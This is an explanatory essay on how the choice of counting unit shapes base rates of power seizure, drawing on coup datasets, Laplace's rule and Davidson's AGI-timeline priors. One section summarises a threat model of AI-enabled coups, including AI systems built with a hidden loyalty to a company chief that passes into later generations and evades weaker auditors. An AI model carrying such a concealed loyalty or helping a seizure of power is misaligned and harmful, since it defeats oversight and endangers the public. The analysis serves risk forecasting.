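# The counting unit in base rates of power seizure

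## What a base rate of power seizure is

A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of something, and forecasters use it as a starting point. For seizures of power, the event is a person or small group taking control of a state by illegitimate means. The base rate is the number of seizures in some record divided by the number of counting units. The counting unit, or denominator, might be the country-year (one country observed for one year), the leader, or the technological transition (a period in which a new technology reshapes economic or military power), and the rate depends on which one is used. These base rates have drawn new interest because some researchers expect advanced AI to make seizures of power easier, and the historical record is an obvious place to start when putting a number on that expectation.

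Changing the unit can reverse a comparison, as air and road travel show. *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003) counts the 433 passengers who died on ten major US airlines from 1992 to 2001, including the 232 aboard the four hijacked planes, and divides by the number of times a passenger took a nonstop flight, which gives 78.6 deaths per billion passenger trips. For driving, it divides driver deaths on rural interstate highways, the safest American roads, by distance, which gives 4.4 deaths per billion kilometres. Driving 1,157 kilometres, the length of an average nonstop flight, is therefore about 65 times as risky as flying. Per trip, however, driving can be safer. One flight carries the same risk as 18 kilometres on the interstate, so a 10-kilometre drive carries a risk of 44 in a billion (arithmetic from the same figures), little more than half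 the risk of a flight.

British figures show the same thing less clearly. A minister told the UK Parliament (2002) that 4 car occupants had died per 100 million journeys in each of the years 1998, 1999 and 2000, while the figures for air passengers were 0, 6 and 4. Air travel was much safer per kilometre. According to an earlier answer to the UK Parliament, the average for 1987 to 1996 was 3.7 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres by car and 0.1 by air. The air figures per journey vary so much because fatal crashes are rare. Power seizures are also rare, so their rate can differ greatly from one short record to the next.

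The American researchers used kilometres for cars but flights for planes because an airline passenger's risk rises with the number of flights and hardly at all with their length. Of 7,071 airline deaths worldwide between 1991 and 2000, 95 per cent happened during take-off and climb or during descent and landing. Any counting unit can reasonably be judged by whether the chance of the event grows roughly in proportion to it. For seizures of power, it is much less obvious what the chance grows with.

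### The parts of a rate

In the flying example, the numerator is the number of deaths, the events that count under the definition in use. The counting unit is one passenger's trip on a nonstop flight. Past exposure is the number of counting units in the record, about 5.5 billion passenger trips (54,061,237 flights times an average of 101.9 passengers). Future exposure is the number in the forecast period, such as the six flights a traveller expects to take next year.

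Using a past rate as a forecast assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. The UK Department for Transport's *Modal comparisons* interprets a casualty rate as the risk a traveller runs per billion kilometres, which works if next year's roads and cars resemble last year's. A past rate of power seizure is a less reliable forecast for a country whose army is replacing soldiers with robots.

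A hazard rate is the chance of the event per unit of exposure, given that it has not happened yet. The condition matters because a leader who has already dismantled a democracy cannot dismantle it again until it recovers.

Suppose the hazard is *p* per year and stays constant. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one event is

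1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an invented hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent from adding the annual risks. Over fifty years it is 39.5 per cent, well below the 50 per cent from addition. The American Scientist researchers doubled the risk of a nonstop flight to get the risk of a one-stop journey, which causes almost no error when the risk per leg is below one in ten million.

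If the hazard varies, each year needs its own term in the product. Nine years at 1 per cent and one year at 10 per cent give 1 − (0.99^9 × 0.90), or 17.8 per cent, nearly double the 9.6 per cent from ten years at 1 per cent. A forecaster who expects a short, dangerous period should consider this before spreading an average hazard evenly across the years.

### Three choices behind a rate

Anyone who computes a base rate chooses which past cases are similar enough to the one at hand (the reference class), which events to count, and how to divide the cases into units. People often make these choices without separating them, which can make comparisons misleading. For example, Evans, Frick and Schwing, in *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, object to a much-quoted comparison of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air with 24 by road. The air figure is passenger deaths per passenger-mile, while the road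 figure is all deaths per vehicle-mile, so the events and the units both differ. The road figure also covers average roads, although the roads that compete with air travel are rural interstates. It also combines drivers with very different risks. A page from the University of Bielefeld cites the same three researchers for the finding that high-risk drivers face over 1,000 times the fatality risk of low-risk ones.

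The same three choices arise with seizures of power. Here is a small invented data set, with five countries and twenty years for each.

| Country | Years | Established democracy? | Leaders | Seizures and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Yes | 5 | None |
| B | 20 | Yes | 4 | One takeover by a sitting president |
| C | 20 | Yes | 5 | None |
| D | 20 | No | 4 | Two successful military coups |
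| E | 20 | No | 2 | One successful military coup, one failed |

If we count only successful military coups across all five countries and divide by country-years, the rate is 3 in 100, or 3 per cent a year.

Changing only the reference class can also change the rate. If the forecast concerns an established democracy, a forecaster may keep just A, B and C, and the rate falls to 0 seizures in 60 country-years. This is weak evidence of safety, because with a true hazard of 1 per cent a year, 60 country-years would pass without a seizure about 55 per cent of the time (0.99^60).

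With all five countries still included, counting the president's takeover in B raises the rate to 4 per cent, and also counting the failed attempt in E raises it to 5 per cent. The definition of a seizure matters far more for the three democracies. Their rate rises from zero to 1 in 60, or 1.7 per cent, because the president's takeover is their only event.

The same three military coups in the same five countries can be counted per leader instead. There were 20 leaders, so the rate is 15 per cent per leader. This sounds much worse than 3 per cent a year, but both rates describe the same history, in which the average leader held office for five years. A forecaster needs to know how many leaders and how many years the forecast period will contain to tell whether the two rates give different forecasts.

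Suppose, finally, that one analyst reports 3 per cent and another 1.7 per cent, and both divide by country-years. Their rates differ because they chose different countries and different events, so arguing about the unit will not settle their disagreement.

### What counts as a seizure

Four kinds of event turn up in discussions of power seizure, and they are not equally easy to count.

The military coup is the easiest kind of power seizure to count, because it has a date and usually a clear outcome. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, described it to Daniel Filan in the 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* as a coup by the military, directed by people inside it, most often senior officers. Troops take important buildings, the plotters announce their victory over the radio, and power changes hands abruptly and illegally.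 Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that the success of such coups depends on what soldiers expect to happen. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another, so the plotters try to convince everyone in uniform that the outcome is already decided. A tenth of an army can therefore prevail over a majority that would have preferred to keep the old government, often without bloodshed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, puts the number of successful coups by military or other elites between 1950 and 2010 at over 200.

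In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, someone already in office removes the checks on their own power. A head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to move authority into the executive branch, until at some point the old legal order is gone. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. No single year is clearly the year of the coup, and he told Filan that the concept is much fuzzier here than for a military coup. This affects the rate. If the takeover in invented country B lasted five years, a coder could mark one country-year or all five, and the rate for the three democracies would be 1.7 per cent or 8.3 per cent.

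In gradual autocratization, or democratic backsliding, a head of state works within the political system to weaken its checks and balances. An executive coup is the extreme form of this process, which may stop well short of abolishing those checks. Davidson's example in 2025 was Hungary. Whether such a case counts in the numerator depends on how far the analyst requires the process to go. This choice matters for rich democracies, which Davidson thinks are quite robust against military coups but have lately looked much less robust against executive coups. A count that excludes gradual cases will miss most of the risk he sees before considering AI.

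Concentration of power without a coup is even harder to count. Hadshar described how it might happen in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. In her scenario, Americans keep the vote, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits to a population without jobs, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Qureshi objected that people who had fought for political rights would be unlikely to give them up. Hadshar answered that they would keep their rights and get richer, but elections would no longer decide anything important.

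That scenario would not appear in a count of coups, because it involves no illegal act and has no date to assign. Hadshar also grants that it would be far more extreme than anything in the past, so an analyst who wants to include it has to find milder cases of concentrated power and argue that they are relevant. Others will prefer to treat it as a different outcome with its own forecast. Either approach is defensible, as long as people comparing estimates use the same one.

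### AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group, or even one person, made possible by their control of advanced AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing in April 2025, mean systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond the AI that existed then. They think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects (the organisations that build the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. A ruler who could replace these people with machines would no longer need their consent.

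Forethought's researchers describe three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of state might press for military robots that obey him personally, and get them during a crisis in which nobody has time to argue about safeguards. The chief executive of an AI company might order its systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the armed forces. Or a few people might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to hack military systems, build weapons in secret, or out-plan all their political opponents. The researchers concede that armies will be careful about what they buy and that methods of detecting hidden loyalties will improve. But they argue that military competition rewards haste, and that auditors with weaker AI may be unable to check a project that is far ahead of them. The risk therefore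 depends heavily on whether one project, or a few people inside it, can gain such a lead. If several rivals stay level, they can watch one another's systems, although the researchers still see a serious risk in that case.

For counting purposes, an AI-enabled coup is defined by the means used, so it cuts across the kinds of seizure above. A president who used AI to strip the legislature of real power would have carried out an executive coup, and officers who used it to deceive their own army would have carried out a military one. A company chief who takes over a state with a robot army fits neither description well. Seizing power with fully autonomous forces has never been technically possible, so the record contains no case of it, and that absence is weak evidence of how often people would have tried if they could. Some researchers also suggest that many potential seizers may be opportunists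 who act only if they get an easy chance. If so, the risk may depend more on the number of such chances than on the number of years.

Researchers who compared the dangers of flying and driving faced a smaller version of this problem. They could not estimate how often attacks like those of September 11 would recur, so they calculated how often such attacks would have had to happen for flying to be as dangerous as driving. The answer was 120 times in ten years, or about once a month. We can also work backwards from a forecast of a seizure of power. If a hypothetical forecast gives a 5 per cent chance over ten years of rapid AI progress, the formula gives a hazard of about 0.5 per cent a year. If we treat the whole period as one technological transition, the same forecast gives a rate of 5 per cent per transition. Each rate can be compared with a different part of the historical record, and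 the forecast may look high against one and low against the other.

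## When changing the counting unit changes the estimate

A short derivation shows when the two rates from the invented coup record, 3 per cent per country-year and 15 per cent per leader, lead to different forecasts.

Suppose the record holds *k* events over a past exposure of *N* units, and the forecast period will hold *F* units. The rate is *k*/*N* per unit, and we assume that it stays constant. Now cut the forecast period into *m* equal slices. If the slices are thin, the chance of an event in any one of them is about *kF*/*Nm*, so the chance of getting through all of them without an event is (1 − *kF*/*Nm*)^*m*. As the slices get thinner, this approaches exp(−*kF*/*N*), where exp(*x*) means the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The chance of at least one event is therefore

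P = 1 − exp(−*kF*/*N*)

The unit affects the forecast only through *F*/*N*, the size of the forecast period relative to the record. Two units with the same *F*/*N* give the same forecast, even if their rates differ.

A ten-year forecast for one of the five invented countries covers 10 country-years, against 100 in the record, so *F*/*N* is 10/100. With three coups in the record, the chance of a coup is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 25.9 per cent. Counting in months lowers the rate from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent, but the forecast period then has 120 units and the record 1,200, so the chance is still 25.9 per cent. Counting by leader also gives 25.9 per cent if leaders keep lasting five years on average, because the country will have two leaders in ten years, against 20 in the record. If terms shorten to two and a half years, it will have four leaders, *F*/*N* will double to 0.2 and the chance will rise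 to 45.1 per cent, while a forecast based on country-years will stay at 25.9 per cent. The forecasts differ because one assumes that the risk comes with each new leader and the other that it comes with each year, and a record in which leaders changed at a steady pace cannot show which is right.

Switching from years to months does not change the estimate, because every past and future year has twelve months, but switching to a unit that accumulates faster and faster over time does. Suppose that a record of 100 years contains two events, and that the pace of technological change, by some measure, has doubled every 25 years and will keep doing so. The next ten years are a tenth as long as the record, but they will contain about 34 per cent as much technological change. Counting events per year gives an 18.1 per cent chance of at least one event in those ten years, while counting them per unit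 of technological change gives 49.4 per cent. The gap would be wider for a forecaster who expects AI to compress decades of progress into a few years.

### Events that have never happened

If *k* is zero, the formula gives a chance of zero in any unit. *First time seeing a rare event* illustrates this problem with the example of a person who has seen thousands of dogs, none with two tails, and then sees one that has two. The same problem arises for the three invented democracies, which went 60 country-years without a military coup, and for AI-enabled coups, since none are on record.

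The usual fix is the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Zabell (1991) calls it the classical form of probability theory's answer to Hume's question of why we expect the future to resemble the past. The rule divides the record into trials, which are occasions when the event either happens or doesn't. If the event happened in *k* of *N* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before we look at the record, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

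For an event that has never happened, the chance in the next trial is 1/(*N* + 2), so the chance that it fails to happen is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). If it does fail, the record has one more trial in it, and the chance of another failure is (*N* + 2)/(*N* + 3), and so on up to (*N* + *F*)/(*N* + *F* + 1). When we multiply these fractions together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success in *F* trials is

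P = *F*/(*N* + *F* + 1)

For one of the invented democracies, with 60 quiet country-years behind the group and ten years ahead, this gives 10/71, or 14.1 per cent.

The extra 1 in the denominator stands for one whole trial, so the number of years it adds depends on how long a trial lasts. The table shows the chance of the event within the next 30 years for three trial lengths. We calculated these figures from the formula, using 365-day years and counting 66 years as 2.2 trials of 30 years.

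| Length of a trial | At the start of the record | After 66 years without the event |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.99% | 31.2% |
| One year | 96.8% | 30.9% |
| Thirty years | 50% | 23.8% |

At the start of the record, the estimate ranges from 50% to nearly 100% depending on the length of a trial, although there is no evidence yet that could justify the difference. After 66 years, daily and yearly trials give estimates within half a percentage point of each other. If we multiply the top and bottom of the formula by the length of a trial, the chance becomes future years divided by the sum of past years, future years and the length of one trial. With daily trials, the extra trial adds one day to 96 years, which makes almost no difference. With 30-year trials, it adds 30 years, and the chance becomes 30/126. The extra trial matters most at the start of a record, when there are no past years in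 the sum.

Even with a sensible trial length, Laplace's starting assumption is hard to defend for rare events. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* points out that it treats a chance between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare cases. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* adds that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them 50 per cent in the first trial. The rule also makes any event certain in the long run, since *F*/(*N* + *F* + 1) approaches 1 as *F* grows. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* describes the biologist's alternative, which leaves a positive probability that a pattern continues for ever, which here would mean that the event never happens.

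### Removing the length of the trial

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) set out to stop the rule's estimate from depending on how finely we divide time. If an event has not happened over a period *N*, their version puts the chance of it happening in the next period *F* at *F*/(*N* + *F*). Laplace's formula approaches this value as the trials get shorter, because the extra trial it adds becomes negligible. After 66 years without the event, the chance of seeing it in the next 30 is 30/96, or 31.3 per cent, whether we count in days, years or centuries.

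The answer depends only on *F*/*N*, as it did for events with a history. The correction therefore gives the same estimate for days and years, but counting by years, leaders or technological change gives different estimates because *F*/*N* differs between those units. A forecaster still has to decide which unit the risk grows with.

The time-invariant rule also gives odd answers for young records. If an event hasn't happened in the first month, the rule gives it a 50 per cent chance of happening in the second. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, mocks this kind of reasoning with the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. We knew before it was built that most buildings last much longer. He accepts the reasoning for records that have run far longer than anyone expected, because by then the long wait outweighs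 whatever we believed at the start.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson wrote that report, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began with a meeting at Dartmouth College, and who each year learned only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what chance that person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

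After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a 16/81, or 20 per cent, chance of AGI in the next 16 years. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years with yearly trials, 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with monthly trials. Davidson kept the sequence of trials and made four of the rule's assumptions adjustable.

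The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at one half. For a calendar year of AI research, Davidson preferred 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He based this on how often comparable things happen. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from that list, he thought a 25 per cent chance of success in 100 years was a conservative guess, which gives a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. Well-known mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he considered them the least relevant comparison. He called all of these arguments weak.

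The number of *virtual successes* controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*G*, then after *n* failures with *v* virtual successes the chance in the next trial is 1/(*G* + *n*/*v*). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, one virtual success lowers the chance to 1 in 200, while ten lower it only to 1 in 110. Davidson mostly used one. He argued that using too few would make 50 years without AGI count as a shock, when someone who began at 1 in 100 should hardly find it surprising.

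With one virtual success, the same cancelling as before turns these inputs into a formula for the whole forecast period:

P = *F*/(*G* + *N* + *F* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *G* is 2. When *G* is 300, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, which is Davidson's figure for calendar years.

The *start date* determines which years of failure count. Davidson's default was 1956, and with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, moving it to 2000 raises the estimated chance of AGI only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. A sceptic could move it back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting about 7,000 years of failure would cut the chance to 0.22 per cent, but it assumes that a year in ancient Egypt was as likely to produce AGI as a year in the 2010s. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, using French income per person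 as a rough guide, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 trials and the chance rose to 3.1 per cent. Measuring trials by progress instead of calendar years therefore raised the estimate about fourteenfold, with the same start date and evidence.

The *trial definition* is the counting unit. Besides calendar years, Davidson tried two measures of effort. In one, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because his uncertainty about the effort needed spanned many orders of magnitude, and he thought each 1 per cent brought a similar amount of progress. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were as follows.

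| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The central estimate nearly quadruples from the top row to the bottom, though the range within each row spans a larger factor. Only part of the increase comes from changing the unit. Switching to computation raised the central figure to about 10 per cent, and most of the remaining increase came from giving half the weight to a later start date, based on a guess at how much computation the human brain uses.

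Davidson combined the rows. He gave each unit an initial weight of 30 per cent, put the remaining 10 per cent on AGI being impossible, and then adjusted the weights according to how surprising the lack of AGI was under each. To show why the weights must change, he imagines a button that makes a popping noise on either 80 per cent or 1 per cent of presses, depending on a coin toss nobody has seen. If the first press is silent, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the 1 per cent setting from 50 to about 83 per cent (our arithmetic). Similarly, when he gave equal weight to calendar years and to a very optimistic version of the computation trial, 64 years without AGI reduced the weight on the optimistic version from 50 to 23 per cent. His combined estimate of the probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

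These figures are out of date. They deliberately leave out what AI systems could do, and later forecasts that include it are much higher. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported that its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. In July 2026, the question list on the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. The definitions differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the forecasts have clearly risen. By contrast, Davidson calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent if 2025 passed without AGI, because in his model time passing without AGI can only lower its probability.

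### Rescaling the first-trial probability

A forecaster who changes the unit must also change the first-trial probability. Otherwise, switching from years to months would turn a 1 in 300 chance per year into a 1 in 300 chance per month, and the estimated chance of AGI in the first year would be about twelve times as high. Davidson avoided this by first setting the chance of success over a period of time, for example 10 per cent in the first 20 years, and then calculating the chance per trial.

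With one virtual success, a 10 per cent chance in 20 years requires a first-trial probability of 1 in 181 for yearly trials and 1 in 2,161 for monthly ones. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 years is 16/260 with yearly trials and 192/3,120 with monthly ones, both 6.2 per cent. Davidson calls a change of unit like this trivial because it leaves the ratio of trials between any two periods, and so *F*/*N*, unchanged. But if the event has never happened, the estimate stays the same only if the forecaster also converts the starting belief into the new unit at the same rate as the record.

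The researcher-year row shows how changing the unit can change the estimate. Davidson reasoned that the calendar-year estimate implicitly relied on the field growing at an ordinary pace, which he took to be 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth of the American research effort from 1930 to 2014. He then chose the researcher-year probability so that a field growing at that pace would get the same forecast in either unit. AI had been growing faster, at about 11 per cent a year judging by the number of published papers, so its forecast was higher when counted in researcher-years.

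At those growth rates, one calendar year of AI research contains about as many 1 per cent increases as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years up to 2020 become about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. *F*/*N* is a quarter in both units, but the forecast rises from 4.2 per cent to 40/498, or 8.0 per cent (our arithmetic, which matches Davidson's result). The forecast rises because the starting belief stays at 300 ordinary years while the amounts of effort before and after 2020 both grow. The result therefore depends on the growth rate we call ordinary. If that rate is 8.6 per cent, the top of the range for individual fields, Davidson's estimate drops to 5.1 per cent.

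He assumed that about five doublings of computation were equivalent to one doubling of research effort, partly because OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold over seven years, a period in which total AI research had roughly doubled. He also had to guess how much companies would spend. The chance would be 7 per cent if the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million, and 13 per cent if it cost $100 billion.

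That guess about spending also determines *F*/*N*. On Davidson's figures, the computation in the largest run grew by about 17.7 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. By 2036 it would grow by another 3.3 factors of ten in the cheap case and 6.3 in the expensive one (our arithmetic). *F*/*N* is therefore 0.19 or 0.36, compared with 0.25 for calendar years. For an event that had already happened several times, counting by computation could lower or raise the forecast, depending on how much companies spend. One practical argument for counting by calendar time is that the number of months in the next 16 years is already known.

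### Is a constant chance right for an invention?

All of these calculations assume that every trial has the same chance of success. But researchers build on earlier results, so AGI was harder to produce in 1957 than in 1970. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that technology presumably improves over time, making AGI more and more likely. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and has three replies.

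The simplest fix is to start the record later. If AI researchers had no chance of succeeding in their first ten years, the trials can begin in 1966. Davidson admits this is only a patch, since the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped from zero in a single year.

He also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty. The chance of finishing all of them in a given year starts very low, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. For comparison, he set these models and the simple one to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years, about 25 per cent. After roughly 35 years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. The simple model gave 4.2 per cent by 2036, while a model with two required achievements gave 5.4 per cent and one with a hundred gave 6.9 per cent. The estimates rose because these models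 put less probability on the early years and more on the later ones.

This agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. If we know that some are still missing after 64 years, we can apply Laplace's rule to each one separately. The chance that all of them are achieved by 2036 is then 20 per cent with one missing, 4 per cent with two and 0.8 per cent with three. So the constant-chance model is a fair approximation for Davidson's isolated observer, who hears nothing about progress, but a much worse one for anyone who can see what is still missing. Most forecasters think they can see at least some of it.

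Davidson's last reply is that the trials are only a way to produce a curve showing how likely AGI is to arrive at each level of total effort. He argues that the result depends mainly on how hard AGI looked at the outset, how much we learn from failure, and how fast effort will grow. Another reasonable curve with the same inputs should change the answer by less than a factor of two. He calls this argument inconclusive, and it doesn't cover cases where we have reason to single out a particular period as unusually likely.

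Some forecasters of AI-enabled seizures of power do single out such a period. Starting the record later, as Davidson suggests, removes the years before the technology existed, but it leaves few or no past trials, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting belief. With no past trials and ten years ahead, a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 a year gives 1.0 per cent, 1 in 300 gives 3.2 per cent and 1 in 50 gives 16.9 per cent (calculated from the formula above, with one virtual success). The forecaster then has to take the first-trial probability from other kinds of seizure, which have their own counting units.

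## Counting by country and year

Most recorded seizures of power are coups, and political scientists usually count them by country-year. They make a table with one row for each country in each year, mark the rows with a coup attempt, and note whether it succeeded.

The country-year is a popular unit partly because governments publish income and growth figures every year, and the Polity project rates each country's institutions every year on a scale from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). Researchers can therefore compare each coup with the conditions of the year before. They also need the country-years without coups, because they can't tell whether poverty makes coups more likely by looking only at countries that had one. Many older sources give only the year of a coup, which is enough for this purpose.

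### The coup data sets

The standard list is Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. They merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events, matched up duplicates, checked doubtful cases against newspaper archives and ended with 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded.

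Over the 61 years, there were on average 7.5 attempts and 3.7 successes a year worldwide. Calculating a rate per country-year also requires a count of countries. With 138 countries, there are 8,418 country-years, and the rates are 5.4 per cent for attempts and 2.7 per cent for successes. With 167 countries, the number in one of the source lists, the rates fall to 4.5 and 2.2 per cent.

Powell and Thyne also removed 52 self-coups, because the executive himself carried them out. Anyone forecasting seizures of power in general would include them. If all 52 succeeded, the rate of successful seizures per country-year, calculated with 138 countries, rises from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent.

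The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a wider definition. It includes self-coups and doesn't require the plotters to take over the state, as long as they remove the incumbent or end his ability to govern. Its current version lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. That is about 5.8 successful coups a year, more than 50% higher than Powell and Thyne's figure.

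These lists keep changing. An earlier version of the Cline Center's list had 1,000 events up to 2023. Of the 161 added since, 29 are successful coups, 56 failed attempts and 76 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne warned on their website in August 2026 that large revisions to their own data were coming. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps another list, is confident that it has all the successful coups, less confident about the attempts and least confident about the plots. A rate of successful coups is therefore more reliable than a rate of attempts, even though it rests on fewer events.

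*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced a third list, Colpus, which records who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. One later update to the Cline Center's list added 67 events, 47 of which came from comparing it with Colpus (Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2020, *Cline Center Coup D'état Project Dataset*).

### What one observation is

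*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, July 2026) shows how researchers turn such a list into country-years. It fits a model of coups to the Cline Center's data. A global game is a model in which many people decide whether to act together, and each has slightly different information about their chances. In this one, a coup attempt starts if the expected benefits of a successful coup are above zero. The benefits depend on income, growth, the age of the regime, its Polity score and the calendar year, plus a random term. Each potential participant then gets a noisy private signal of the regime's strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least as large as the regime's strength.

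Each observation in the paper is a country-year. Three of its tables list 4,678 country-years without a coup and 398 with one, of which 173 had a successful coup. Several coups in one country in the same year count as one, so the rate is the chance of at least one coup in a year rather than the average number of coups. The 398 include 98 conspiracies, which Baker and colleagues treat as weak attempts that failed. These 5,076 country-years are the ones with complete data on income, institutions and the other variables, out of 10,764 in the full panel.

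The best guess is that this panel covers 138 countries in every year from 1945 to 2022. That would match its total of 10,764 country-years exactly (138 × 78), and the paper's average of 10.76 country-years with a coup per calendar year also implies 78 years. The paper describes the panel as roughly 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, which would give only about 9,400 country-years. If the guess is right, the panel includes years before independence, when many countries had no national government to overthrow. It may also leave out some countries that never had a coup, since the world has more than 138.

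The table gives the rates. We calculated them from the counts in the sources, and the Powell and Thyne row assumes 138 countries.

| Record | Country-years | Attempts | Successes | Attempt rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 8,418 (assumed) | 457 | 227 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Baker and colleagues, full panel | 10,764 | 839 | 376 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| The same, without conspiracies | 10,764 | 641 | 376 | 6.0% | 3.5% |
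| Baker and colleagues, complete data only | 5,076 | 398 | 173 | 7.8% | 3.4% |

Dropping more than half of the panel's country-years barely changes the rate, so those country-years must have had coups about as often as the rest. Dropping the conspiracies lowers the attempt rate by nearly a quarter.

### How the rate moves within the unit

Powell and Thyne's list shows an average of 3.7 successful coups a year, or 2.7 per cent per country-year. The first figure implies a 97.5 per cent chance of at least one successful coup somewhere in the world next year, while the second is the chance for one average country. A forecast of AI-enabled coups could concern one country, any country with advanced AI, or the whole world, and each covers a different number of country-years.

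Few countries have a coup risk close to the average. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) combined several statistical models to forecast coup attempts in 161 countries. They expected about five attempts, an average of 3.1 per cent per country, but their estimates ranged from 12 per cent for Burundi to much lower figures for rich countries. They thought even five was probably too high, because their models relied on data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, and there had been only two to four a year since 2001.

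The United States ranked 103rd, with an annual risk of about 2 per cent. Ward and Beger attribute this to its infant mortality, which is high for a developed country. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of an attempt over ten years is 18 per cent. That seems far too high for a country that has never had a military coup, so such models' estimates for individual countries need care, especially for unusual ones.

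In the 2026 paper by Baker and colleagues, an average country-year has a 7.8 per cent chance of a coup or conspiracy. By our rough calculation from the paper's coefficients, the chance falls to about 1 per cent if income rises from about $5,000 to $50,000 a head, the age of the regime from 16 to 70 years, and the Polity score from −1 to 10. Age and income account for most of the fall, and the Polity score for much less.

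The choice of data set and start date can matter as much as the choice of countries. In September 2024, users of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, were estimating the chance of a successful coup in Africa within six months. efosong (2024) divided the record into half-years and calculated the share that had at least one successful coup, using both data sets and several start dates.

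| Record starts in | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53% | 66% |
| 1980 | 48% | 59% |
| 2000 | 39% | 49% |
| 2010 | 42% | 53% |
| 2020 | 85% | 83% |

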